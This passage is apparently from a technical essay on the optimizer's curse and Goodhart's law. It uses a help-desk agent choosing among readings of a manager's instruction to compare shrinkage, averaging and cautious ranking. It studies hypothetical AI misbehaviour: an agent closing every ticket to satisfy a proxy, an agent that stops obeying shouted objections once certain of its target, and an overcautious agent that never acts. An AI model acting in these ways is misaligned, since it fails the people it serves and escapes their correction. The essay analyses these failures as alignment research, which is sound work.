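With equal errors, the agent still closes the tickets, although it now expects little from doing so. With unequal errors, it picks R1, though it would pick R2 again if the error for R2's kind of reading were below about 0.33. So shrinkage changes which reading the agent adopts only if the agent has evidence that some kinds of reading are less reliable than others, or that their plans tend to be worth less. The agent can't get that evidence from the size of the scores.

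A normal distribution also describes the interpretation gap poorly. The gap is zero if the reading is the intended one and may be very large if it is not, so a reading's reliability depends mostly on its plausibility. Averaging each plan's score over the readings, weighted by their plausibility, accounts for this directly.

The way the agent collects its past cases can also bias them, because a manager is more likely to explain what an instruction meant after something has gone wrong. Records built from these explanations would contain too many misreadings, so the agent would learn to distrust scores more than it should.

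### Estimating the prior from the estimates themselves

Someone who knows $\sigma$ can estimate the prior from the scores themselves. In the normal model, theScores have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, so subtracting $\sigma^2$ from their observed variance gives an estimate of $\tau^2$, and their average gives an estimate of $m$. This approach is called empirical Bayes.

In the example of the ten boxes of gold coins, the nine noisy boxes were marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. These marks have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The noise, which is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, has a variance of 66.5, leaving only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. $B$ is therefore about 0.07, and the mark of 60 shrinks to 49.4. The agent takes the noise-free box marked 50, which is the right choice, but the margin is thin and nine noisy marks don't determine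 the mean precisely.

A hierarchical model also treats $m$ and $\tau$ as uncertain and gives them their own priors. In Smith and Winkler's version, each estimate moves toward a weighted average of a mean chosen in advance and the mean of the current estimates.

In the July 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached a similar remedy in a 2007 paper on decision trees. Smith and Winkler considered one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while Gelman's group considered many choices between two options, like the help desk's choice of a method for each type of complaint. The group tested hierarchical Bayes and the parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap treats a fitted model as the truth, simulates new estimates from it, repeats the selection and measures how much the estimates for the selected options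 exceed their true values in the model. Gelman thinks both papers illustrate one general principle, and that Smith and Winkler argued better for its importance.

Technology companies can estimate priors well because they run thousands of similar experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed for Meta's A/B tests, in which the company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with the rest. Meta tends to launch the versions with the best results, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse.

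Mudd and colleagues first tested ordinary shrinkage, with the same $\tau$ for every experiment. In 10,000 simulated experiments, shrinkage with the right prior removed the bias however strict the selection threshold was. But when the true effects had heavy tails and the method assumed a normal prior, it shrank the few very large effects far too much, and in extreme cases it did worse than no correction.

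Their hybrid method gives each experiment its own prior variance. In the notation used here, it replaces $\tau^2$ with

$$\frac{(V - m)^2 + \tau^2}{4},$$

which grows as the estimate gets further from the prior mean. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, ordinary shrinkage reduces an estimate of 2 to 1.0 and an estimate of 10 to 5.0. The hybrid method reduces them to 1.1 and 9.6. It takes a very large estimate almost at face value.

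Mudd and colleagues then tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Measured against the repeats, the average error (in thousandths) was 1.280 for the original estimates, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with the hybrid method, 21 percent lower than for the original estimates. Part of the remaining error must come from noise in the repeats.

Leaving extreme estimates alone makes sense when very large true effects are more common than very large errors. Among readings, very large errors are probably more common. With the unequal errors from the complaints case, the hybrid formula gives R2 a posterior mean of 0.45 and R1 only 0.32, so the agent goes back to closing the tickets. The formula is more accurate for A/B tests, but here it undoes the correction because it treats R2's extreme score as a sign that the prior was too narrow.

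Mudd and colleagues also explain when an agent with a good prior must still correct for selection. If a company tests many different changes and estimates the effects of those it launches, the posterior needs no further adjustment. It does need adjusting if the company tests a single change many times and uses only the tests that passed the threshold, because the true effect is the same in all of them and the company has discarded the unfavourable results. An agent would make that mistake if it scored one reading under many different assumptions and kept only the runs in which the reading ranked first.

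### Rankings of charities and threats

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post from February 2026, applies Smith and Winkler's formula to the ranking of charities. In its model, the number of lives that a programme saves has a standard deviation of 100, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50. The winner's estimate is typically about 25 percent above the truth. The model then adds speculative programmes with errors four times as large but the same distribution of true values. One of these wins 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly, and a donor who ignored them all would save nearly twice as many lives on average.

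Shrinkage removes the overestimate and improves the choices. If the better-studied programmes still have errors of 50, each of their estimates gets 80 percent of the weight and the prior gets 20 percent. For the speculative programmes, these weights are reversed. Shrinking the speculative estimates is better than ignoring those programmes, since an exceptionally promising one can still be chosen.

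The same blogger later modelled rankings of threats to human survival, where the uncertainty is much greater. Each of 100 threats has a true probability drawn from a power law, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the top-ranked threat looks about 60,000 times as probable as it really is.

Smith and Winkler's remedy would apply a smaller discount, because it uses the posterior mean instead of the median. In this model, a threat with an estimated probability of 1 percent has a median true probability of about one in 3 million, but the mean is about one in 80,000 because a few such threats really are severe. The remedy would therefore divide the estimate by about 800. If the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 10 instead of 100, it would divide by only about 14. Nobody can use past human extinctions to check which error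 size is closer to the truth, because there have been none.

### When nobody knows the prior

A former research analyst at GiveWell, which recommends charities partly by their estimated cost-effectiveness, has argued that this lack of data is normal for the decisions where the curse matters most. In the analyst's view, the Bayesian remedy is a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve. The analyst's main example is treating people for light infections with certain intestinal worms. The case for treatment relies on extrapolating from a study in a place with much heavier infections and other kinds of worm. Researchers can discount each step of the extrapolation, but the analyst argues that they can't do so reliably, and that choosing a prior only adds another guess.

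The guess at $m$ and $\tau$ can decide which option wins. In the two-option example, with $m = 3$ and $\tau = 2$, an estimate of 5 with an error of 1 beat an estimate of 9 with an error of 4. Raising $\tau$ above 2.55 or $m$ above 3.67 would make the noisier option win. Two estimates are too few to determine $m$ or $\tau$ that precisely.

Defenders of the remedy reply that every way of choosing rests on unproven assumptions. Taking the estimates at face value means assuming that $\tau$ is far larger than the errors, which is seldom believable. A rough prior may shrink the scores too much or too little, but without any correction the winner's score is predictably too high. This is a good argument for some shrinkage, but it doesn't show how much. When the amount changes which option wins, the agent still has no firm basis for its choice.

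The analyst suggests favouring options that look good under several models. Defenders answer that an option selected for the number of models that support it may also have been lucky. That is true, but luck has less effect when the models make different mistakes, because an option then needs several independent errors in its favour. An agent can apply the same test to priors by checking whether its choice still looks good under every prior it considers reasonable.

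GiveWell has said that it looked for a way to adjust for the curse, found nothing promising, and relies on closer scrutiny of its evidence. Yet it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 to allow for the chance that the original result would not hold up. In the normal model with a prior mean of zero, this factor corresponds to an error 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects. So GiveWell already makes a large correction of this kind, but bases it on judgement about a single case.

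When errors are purely random, an agent can also remove the bias without a prior by choosing with one set of estimates and predicting with a second, independent set. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that this makes the choice less accurate, since only part of the evidence goes into it. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting, a refinement in which the two halves of the data swap roles, was the least biased method when the treatments were similar.

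This doesn't help with readings, for which the agent still needs past cases. A help-desk agent could collect these for common instructions, since it receives many of them and managers often correct its work. It would have few or none for a plan like closing every ticket with one command.

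## Scoring every plan under every reading

Shrinkage corrects a reading's score using records of how similar readings turned out. An agent that has a plausibility for each reading can also use the plausibilities directly. It scores every plan under every reading, including readings that would never recommend that plan, and averages the results:

$$\bar U(\pi) = \sum_i p_i \, U_i(\pi).$$

The agent then carries out the plan with the highest average score across readings. The earlier rule judged each plan by its highest score under any reading, so the only change is that an average replaces the maximum.

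### The complaints case in full

| Plan | R1 (0.55) | R2 (0.15) | R3 (0.05) | R4 (0.25) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work the cases | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Close all tickets | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Stop new complaints | 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Send replies | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.295 |

Staff who solve 40 percent of the problems also close those tickets and write to those customers, so working the cases does fairly well under R2 and R4 too. The automatic reply links to a help page, which solves a few problems. Working the cases has the highest average, 0.41, and almost half of that comes from readings the manager did not mean.

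Since R1 is the intended reading, its column shows what each plan is worth. An agent that adopts R2 expects 1.00 and gets 0. Its disappointment of 1.00 is well above the minimum of 0.60 that followed from the achievable values alone. An agent that averages across the readings expects 0.41 and gets 0.40.

The match is that close partly by luck. But if the plausibilities are right, $\bar U(\pi)$ is the plan's expected true worth. As with shrinkage, the prediction is then right on average, and no other rule based on the same information does better. If the achievable values are evidence about what the manager meant, the agent can replace the $p_i$ with probabilities updated on that evidence.

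The choice also stays the same under fairly large errors in the plausibilities. Suppose the agent moves some of R1's plausibility to R2. The average score for working the cases stays at 0.41, because that plan scores 0.40 under both readings. The agent switches to closing the tickets only once R2's plausibility exceeds 0.41, which leaves R1 with less than 0.29.

Picking the most plausible reading would have led to the same plan here, but the two methods can lead to different plans. Sending the automatic message takes one command, so the agent could do that first and then work the cases. If this plan scores 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.90 under the four readings, its average is 0.51. An agent that considered only R1 would have no reason to send the message.

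### Rescaling one reading

The average depends on each reading's scale, which its ranking of the plans does not determine. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* distinguishes two ways of changing the scale. Adding a constant $b$ to $U_i$ raises every plan's average by $p_i b$, so it does not change their order, but multiplying $U_i$ by a positive number can change it.

If R3's scores are 100 times as large, stopping new complaints averages 4.78 and working the cases averages 0.91, so the agent takes down the complaints form. R3 still has a plausibility of only 0.05 and still ranks the plans in the same order. A factor of 9 would have been enough to produce this choice. Multiplying a reading's scores by 100 affects the choice in the same way as multiplying its plausibility by 100, which would give R3 84 percent of the total weight.

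A large factor can be correct. For example, if the manager meant R3, the reason might be that a regulator will shut the company down if complaints pass some limit by Friday. Then a 5 percent chance of R3 might well justify taking down the form. But R3's ranking of the plans doesn't show whether the stakes are that high.

One common answer is to rescale every reading so that its best available plan scores 1 and its worst scores 0. If doing nothing is the worst plan under every reading, the averages become 0.75 for working the cases, 0.40 for sending replies, 0.15 for closing the tickets and 0.08 for stopping new complaints. Because the best plan under every reading now scores 1, adopting the highest-scoring reading can no longer favour readings that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong thinks rescaling removes that problem entirely, though he grants that every known method introduces small distortions.

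The distortions can be large. Suppose the agent could also delete the account of everyone who complained, which would score −5 under R1 and stay within the existing range under the other readings. R1's scores would then run from −5 to 0.40, so rescaling would divide them by 5.4. Under R1, the advantage of working the cases over doing nothing would shrink from 1 to 0.07. Adding a plan that the agent was never going to choose would therefore give sending replies the highest average.

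*Best utility normalisation method to date?* discusses a method that ignores the worst plan and scales each reading so that the best policy scores 1 more than a random one. Each reading then has an equal chance to move the outcome away from what random behaviour would produce. But random behaviour is hard to define. For the help desk, it could mean choosing at random among the four plans or pressing random keys, and these give different scales.

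The agent could instead look for a unit that means the same under every reading. It might ask how many hours of staff time the manager would give up for complete success if the instruction meant R1, and then ask the same about R2, R3 and R4.

### Armstrong's case for averaging

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argues that no Goodhart problem remains if people account well for all their uncertainty about a goal. He later defended part of this claim with the example of a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, where an empty square lies between a left square and a right square. Under one reading of its goal, the robot earns 1 for every turn it spends in the left square, and under the other, it earns 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot gives the left reading a probability of 50.1 percent and can't learn anything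 more.

The best plan is to go left and stay there. This earns 0.501 per turn on average, while dividing the time equally earns less than 0.5 because the robot wastes turns crossing the middle. The plan can look like a typical Goodhart failure, since a tiny difference in probability makes the right square irrelevant. Armstrong asks what someone who wanted the robot on the right would have said before learning which reading was more likely. If each reading was equally likely to come out ahead, that person would also have told the robot to follow the more likely one, so the result is bad for them only in hindsight.

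On this view, people fear such outcomes because they know things about their goals that the robot's readings leave out. Armstrong's conditions for not worrying are that the agent averages over the readings, that the readings share a suitable scale, that the intended reading is on the list and isn't unfairly marked down as implausible, and that the readings include any diminishing returns. He considers the plausibility condition the hardest to meet. If the agent treats simpler readings as more plausible, it will tend to underrate the intended one, which often has requirements that the simpler ones lack.

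Diminishing returns can change the robot's behaviour. Suppose that after $n$ turns in a square, the next turn there earns $1/(\log n + 1)$. After a thousand turns, the robot earns about 0.13 for another one. If it also discounts future rewards, the best plan visits both squares infinitely often, provided each reading has a nonzero probability.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, a 2018 post by Armstrong, works through a larger case. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Investing an amount in a variable raises it to about the square root of that amount. An agent whose goal mentions only the five known variables spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest.

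Averaging over which 100 of the thousand unknown variables matter gives each one a tenth of the weight of a known variable. With square-root returns, the best investment in a variable is proportional to the square of its weight, so the five known variables get a third of the budget and the unknown ones get two-thirds. If returns didn't diminish, the known variables would still get everything. So the agent's uncertainty protects the unknown variables only if it also knows that returns diminish.

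Armstrong then makes some variables 40 times as hard to raise. He also replaces the average of the variables people care about with their minimum, to represent the idea that losing any one valuable thing would ruin the rest. When only a few variables are hard to raise, the agent neglects them and accepts the risk that people care about one of them. When 40 variables are hard to raise, the chance that people care about at least one of them is almost 99 percent, and the agent raises every variable.

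The 2019 post applies the same idea to a warning. A robot crosses a room to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, so it goes around the baby and smashes the vases. Armstrong would have the robot treat the penalty as an example of what people value. From other labelled examples, it estimates that people value about one in six kinds of object, at a tenth of the penalty for the baby. It then chooses a route that takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, at an average cost of

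$$9 + 10 \times \tfrac{2}{6} \approx 12.3.$$

The estimate of one in six may be too low. In Armstrong's example, the designers start at one in twelve, revise this to one in nine, and stop at one in six, though the right figure is one in three. A robot that noticed the pattern in these corrections could go directly to one in three, and would then risk only one unknown object.

This reply works well for a designer who knows what kind of mistake people make but not how large it is. It is weaker when nobody has thought of that kind of mistake. Armstrong concedes that people may well be uncertain in ways that the agent's model cannot contain.

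General doubt about a goal does not help by itself, either. *All I know is Goodhart*, another of his posts from 2019, writes the true utility as $U = V + W$, where $V$ is the measure and $W$ is the unknown difference. If $W$ is as likely to be any given function as its negative, it averages to zero, so an agent that maximizes the average of $U$ maximizes $V$. An agent that adopted R2 would still close every ticket, even if it thought R2 was equally likely to overstate or understate each plan's true worth by the same amount.

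What changes the choice is knowing the direction of the error. Suppose the agent knows that the plan $\pi_V$ that maximizes $V$ is truly worth less than some default plan $\pi_0$. Substituting $V + W$ for $U$ and rearranging gives

$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi_V) > V(\pi_V) - V(\pi_0) \ge 0.$$

The possible errors are no longer symmetric, so the agent has a reason not to choose $\pi_V$. But as a commenter pointed out, if $W$ could be almost any function, the agent can infer little about the value of $W$ for other plans from its low value for one. The agent could avoid the command that closes every ticket and choose one that closes all but three.

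### A list of flawed readings

Abram Demski once claimed that Bayes' rule overcomes regressional Goodhart. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he withdraws the claim and answers Armstrong. His first objection is the intuition that if optimizing a somewhat wrong goal is dangerous, optimizing a weighted average of several such goals should be dangerous too, because the average is another somewhat wrong utility function. The average may be closer to the right utility function and so withstand harder optimization, but that is only a difference of degree.

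The objection is stronger when the agent searches among unfamiliar plans. Readings that fit the same past instructions will mostly agree about ordinary plans, since the instructions were about those, but will differ more about unusual ones. An agent looking for the highest average therefore has a reason to search among unusual plans, which may score far higher under several readings than any ordinary plan can. Such a plan may still have the highest average despite a very low score under another reading, if that reading is implausible enough to get little weight.

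His second objection concerns calibration. Estimates are calibrated if nobody can improve them by moving all the estimates at a given level up or down. If plans valued above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would eventually lower such estimates to 0.5, and its top choices might then be plans valued at 0.989. Bayesian learning alone does not guarantee calibration, since an agent with a wrong prior can keep overestimating even as it updates on disappointing results.

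Overestimates can matter even when the best plan still scores highest, because they can also affect earlier steps in a decision, as Demski points out. If the help-desk agent overvalues the plans that a bulk-editing tool makes possible, it may pay too much for the tool before comparing any of those plans.

An agent learns to calibrate estimates of a certain kind by making many of them and seeing the results, so it learns little about extreme values it has rarely met. For this reason, Demski thinks calibration greatly reduces regressional Goodhart but does not remove extremal Goodhart.

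### When the intended reading is missing

Many guarantees for Bayesian methods assume realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Demski points out that without realizability, an agent's beliefs may never settle, because different pieces of evidence keep favouring different wrong hypotheses.

Suppose the agent in the complaints case never thinks of R1 and divides R1's plausibility among the other readings in proportion to their own. R2 then has a plausibility of 0.33, R3 of 0.11 and R4 of 0.56. Sending replies has the highest average score, 0.53, compared with 0.42 for working the cases. The agent expects 0.53 and gets 0.10, even though it averaged correctly over every reading on its list.

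The remaining readings might still have led to the right plan, since working the cases scores moderately well under two of them. A commenter on Demski's post argued that the intended reading need not be on the list if every plan it would rule out is also ruled out by some listed reading. That could work for an agent that lets any reading veto a plan, but it does not work for one that averages scores across readings. Both R3 and the missing R1 give a low score to sending replies, but R3 has too little plausibility for its low score to rule that plan out.

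Armstrong replied to Demski that he avoids the problem by defining the desired utility function as the output of a process that builds it from human preferences. The set of possible functions, if large enough, then includes the desired one by definition. Demski answered that he prefers methods that work without this assumption, since people don't exactly have utility functions. Armstrong's definition guarantees that the agent has a true target, but whether that target is what people wanted depends on how well someone designed the process.

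In the 2021 post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong accepts that the Goodhart problem will always remain if the agent's readings leave out important variables. An agent whose readings mention only economic output and human survival will not value happiness, however it weights those readings. Putting a variable in the wrong category, such as treating something essential as merely nice to have, is nearly as bad.

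Errors in the weights usually do less damage than leaving out the correct reading. Suppose an agent knows that one of ten variables is essential, but not which one, and that losing it would make everything else worthless. Giving up any one of the ten then lowers the expected value by a tenth. If the agent wrongly believes that two of them are essential, it estimates the loss as a fifth and is somewhat too careful. If the essential variable is missing from its list, it expects no loss from giving that variable up. But even with the right weights, the agent will give up one of the ten whenever doing so raises the value of everything else by more than about 11 percent, and one time in ten that variable will be the essential one.

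### When averaging sacrifices the intended reading

Demski's remaining objection applies even if the intended reading is on the list and has the right plausibility. A plan can score so well under the other readings that the agent accepts the worst possible score under the intended one. He estimates that the agent is guaranteed to take a reading into account only if that reading's weight is above one half.

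The condition follows from comparing two plans. Let all scores lie between 0 and 1. The intended reading's best plan has an average of at least $p_c A_c$, whatever the other readings give it. If the agent chooses plan $\pi$, that plan's average is at least as high, and it is at most $p_c U_c(\pi) + (1 - p_c)$. Therefore

$$U_c(\pi) \ge A_c - \frac{1 - p_c}{p_c}.$$

If complete success is possible under the intended reading ($A_c = 1$), the right-hand side is positive when $p_c$ is above one half. For R1, $A_c$ is only 0.40, so the guarantee requires a plausibility above 0.71, but R1's plausibility is 0.55.

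An agent can close every ticket, take down the form and send an automatic reply with three commands. Suppose this combined plan scores 0.10 under R1 and gets the highest possible scores under the other readings: 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. Its average is 0.48, so it beats working the cases, even though its true worth is 0.10. If the agent has also thought of sending replies before working the cases, that plan still wins with 0.51. But the averaging rule doesn't guarantee that such a compromise exists or that the agent will find it.

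Demski illustrates this with an agent that thinks its goal is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples. It might make an object that counts as both. But if each such object takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple, the agent gets a higher average by making only one product and ignoring the other reading. Armstrong's robot behaves the same way. If it is given an additional square that earns 0.7 under the left reading and 0.5 under the right reading, it goes there, for an average of 0.60. If the new square earns 1.5 and −0.1 instead, the robot still goes there, even though doing nothing would have scored higher under the right reading.

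Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half holds only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable sharply lowers that function, the average also falls sharply, so the agent will usually protect the variable. The complaints example supports him. Suppose customers leave the company when they find their unsolved complaints closed, so R1 gives the combined plan −0.10 instead of 0.10. The plan's average drops to 0.37, and working the cases has the highest average again.

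Demski accepted that further assumptions could help but did not want to rely on one about resources. He found it more promising that plausible readings tend to overlap, because they are attempts to generalize from the same evidence. This overlap makes it hard to satisfy most readings while completely failing one, but he doubted that it would be enough. The two agreed that adding such information reduces the problem, but neither claimed to know that it eliminates the problem.

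Demski also mentions a different way to combine readings, which is to multiply their scores after raising each to the power of its plausibility:

$$\prod_i U_i(\pi)^{p_i}.$$

If scores can't be negative, a plan that scores 0 under any reading then scores 0 overall. Working the cases gets 0.39, the combined plan gets 0.27, and the other three plans in the table get 0. The product also solves the scale problem, since multiplying R3's scores by 100 multiplies every plan's result by the same number. But the choice now depends on where each reading's zero is, and a far-fetched reading can be enough to rule out a plan. Sending replies scores 0 only because of R3, which has a plausibility of 0.05. Demski expects the proposal to have problems too, and offers it only to show that there are alternatives to averaging.

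### What more learning can't correct

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, explains why learning more about what people want may not be enough for an agent to escape these problems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the title phrase for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. An agent that strongly optimizes a measure of people's values will tend to find the places where the measure is too high, even if it has no wish to exploit them.

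The article distinguishes three things, using letters that have nothing to do with the earlier $U_i$, $T_i$ and $V_i$. $V$ is what people truly value. $T$ is the formal target that the designers gave the agent, in the hope that it means $V$. $U$ is the agent's current estimate of $T$. The total error splits into two gaps:

$$U - V = (U - T) + (T - V).$$

Evidence brings $U$ closer to $T$, which the agent is trying to estimate, but it does not change $T - V$, because the agent treats $T$ as correct by definition. Any mistake the designers made in specifying $T$ remains, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a plan that exploits the mistake because it searches more plans.

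In the article's example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it treats what people say as evidence and stops when someone shouts at it to stop. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and concludes that the target, as defined, calls for giving people heroin. Shouting no longer stops it, because it already has all the information about brains that the definition requires.

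A less dramatic version of this could happen at the help desk. Suppose the designers define the intended reading as the one that best predicts which weekly reports managers approve. Busy managers approve almost any report that shows no open tickets, so the agent becomes more confident in R2 as it sees more approvals. If R2's plausibility grows at R1's expense, the agent starts closing every ticket once that plausibility passes 0.41. The agent is learning as designed, but it made better decisions when it had seen fewer approvals.

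Uncertainty about $T$ had been protecting the managers in that case, and a cautious agent might avoid any plan it was unsure about. Arbital warns that this works only if the agent's uncertainty about $T$ is large whenever $U$ and $V$ are far apart. A wide search will tend to find exceptions, some where the agent has underestimated its uncertainty and others where it knows $T$ precisely but $T$ is wrong.

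Designers could give the agent a target it can never become certain about, but if no evidence can reduce its uncertainty, human objections can't either, and the agent has no reason to listen to them. They could also make the agent avoid every plan that might be bad under any reasonable account of human values. Such an agent might never act, and its designers would be tempted to switch off this caution in cases that looked safe. A wide search could then find the flaws in their definition of a safe case.

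Arbital's article says that nobody has stated convincingly when Goodhart's curse applies, but suggests that an asymmetry may be part of the answer. Making people happy would produce more smiles, but an agent that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces and produce no happiness. The complaints table has the same asymmetry, since working the cases scores 0.40 under R2 but closing every ticket scores 0 under R1.

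## Checking the chosen reading and limiting the search

An agent that has no trustworthy prior, or that may have left the intended reading off its list, can still make a bad choice less likely or less harmful. It can test the chosen reading on new evidence, rank plans by a cautious estimate, limit its search, or ask whoever gave it the goal. Each method has drawbacks, and some cannot reveal a misreading.

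### Testing the winner on new evidence

A second, independent estimate of the chosen option removes the selection bias. Its errors did not affect the choice, so they average zero whichever option was chosen. When the help desk's highest forecast averages 0.50 for methods worth 0.40, a new forecast of the chosen method averages 0.40.

If the agent has to split its data in half to get that second estimate, the estimates it uses for choosing have errors $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options one standard deviation apart, this lowers the chance of picking the best one from 73 to 63 percent.

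Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, offers a well-studied case. An algorithm called Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves the estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The maximum is over noisy estimates, so it is usually too high, and the excess spreads to the estimates for earlier states. The remedy proposed by van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, is to keep two tables, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and train them on separate experiences. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value:

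$$r + \gamma \, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s', a')\big).$$

At random, the algorithm updates one table or the other, and it can use both when it acts, so it does not waste data.

In one of van Hasselt's tests, a simulated roulette player could make any of 170 bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 with one learning rate and more than $9 with another. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

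The second estimate is right on average for the option that won, but that option may not be the best one. Van Hasselt also proves that the estimate is therefore too low, on average, for the best option's value whenever the agent might pick wrongly. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) compares such methods with taking the highest average, and finds that their bias and variance depend heavily on the problem. With large neural networks, a popular version of the algorithm trains only one network and removes only part of the overestimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two, and reports less overestimation and better overall results on 57 Atari games.

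### Programs that keep whatever scores better

Some systems built on language models now improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, scoring it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, treat each such step as a choice among noisy estimates. In the notation used for shared errors, the measured gain of candidate $k$ is $V_k = \mu_k + C + e_k$. The shared error $C$ arises because every candidate faces the same tasks and the same current version. If the true gains have standard deviation $\tau$ and the specific errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its gain on fresh tasks by an average of

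$$\kappa_K \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ standard normal variables, 1.03 for four candidates. Suppose $\tau$ is 3 percentage points. With 16 tasks, $\sigma$ might be about 5.6 points, and the formula gives an overstatement of 5.1. With 256 tasks, $\sigma$ falls to 1.4 and the overstatement to 0.6.

When most changes are harmful, accepting only apparent improvements makes the overstatement worse. A change that lowers performance by one standard error looks like an improvement 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. If the average proposal has a true effect of $\mu$, which is negative when most are harmful, and the candidates share no error, the best rule for one decision is to require a measured gain above $-\mu\sigma^2/\tau^2$. With an average harm of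 2 points and errors twice as large as the spread of true gains ($\sigma = 2\tau$), that threshold is 8 points.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. They checked the results on 600 tasks that were not used to write or choose the instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites did, depending on the setting. In a study whose design they fixed in advance, when the models chose instructions using 16 tasks, the final scores were 13 to 20 points above real accuracy. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions, but not for mathematics.

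Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help over whole runs. With 16 tasks, a shrinkage rule with a prior from earlier runs ended 2.1 points below the simple rule of keeping the best-looking change, though the 95 percent interval just included zero. Choosing on half the tasks and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. A standard significance test did much worse on question sorting, losing 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another. One possible reason is that the loop reuses its tasks. The current version's score still includes any luck it had on them, so a later candidate has to beat an inflated score, which makes the simple rule stricter than it looks.

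Fresh tasks did make the loop's estimate of its own progress more accurate. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused tasks took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so a check of this size can reveal a large overstatement but can't confirm a small improvement.

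All 600 held-out tasks used the same definition of a correct answer as the selection tasks, so the audit would not have caught an error in that definition. The help desk would have the same problem if it tested R2 on another week's tickets, because R2 scores 1.00 every time.

New evidence can expose a misreading only if it concerns what the manager meant. Before closing any tickets, the agent could show the manager a draft of the report it would send on Friday, including the line "100 tickets closed, no problems solved", and see how the manager reacts. A draft that showed only the number of open tickets would not help, because the manager's approval would be consistent with both R1 and R2.

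### Ranking by a pessimistic estimate

An agent can also penalize uncertain options before it chooses, most simply by subtracting a multiple of each estimate's standard deviation from that estimate. In the earlier case of ten actions, the agent picked a bad, noisily estimated action about 90 percent of the time. If it subtracts two standard deviations from every estimate, a bad action needs an estimate of roughly 208 to win, and the agent picks one only about 6 percent of the time. Unlike shrinkage, this method needs no prior mean, but the agent still has to know how large the errors are.

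*Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) describes a similar rule, maxmin Q-learning, which keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. Adding more estimates reduces overestimation but eventually makes the values too low.

One proposal from the alignment literature applies the idea to all of an agent's hypotheses, about both the world and its goal. The agent ranks each plan by a value it is very confident the plan will reach. Suppose action A is almost certain to be worth 1. Action B has a 99 percent chance of being worth 10,101,012 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −1,000,000,000, so its average is about 2. (The value of the good outcome is corrected from 10,000,002 in the original example, which would make the average about −100,000.) An agent that compares averages chooses B. But if the true chance of disaster is higher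 by one in a billion, B's average drops to about 1, which is no better than A's.

No agent estimates probabilities that precisely. At any confidence level above 99 percent, B's lower bound is −1,000,000,000, so the cautious agent takes A and looks for an easy, safe way to learn more about B. The proposal also raises the required confidence with the number of options, since a longer list contains larger errors. For half a million independent options, the proposed level is about 99.9999 percent. The agent then has to track very implausible hypotheses, which takes much more computation than averaging over the likely ones.

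In the complaints case, a cautious agent chooses the right plan, which is to work the cases. With at least 90 percent confidence, working the cases scores at least 0.40, sending replies scores at least 0.10, and the other two plans score at least 0. At 99 percent confidence, the lower bound is 0.10 for working the cases and 0 for the other three plans.

A far-fetched reading can change that. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the manager wanted nobody to change anything on the help desk before an audit, and that all four plans score −1 under this reading. The averages barely change, and working the cases still averages 0.40 after the other readings' plausibilities are reduced to account for the new one. But at a confidence level above 99 percent, every plan has a bound of −1, while doing nothing has a bound of 0. Someone can usually think of a reading under which a given plan does harm,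 so an agent that is cautious enough will never act.

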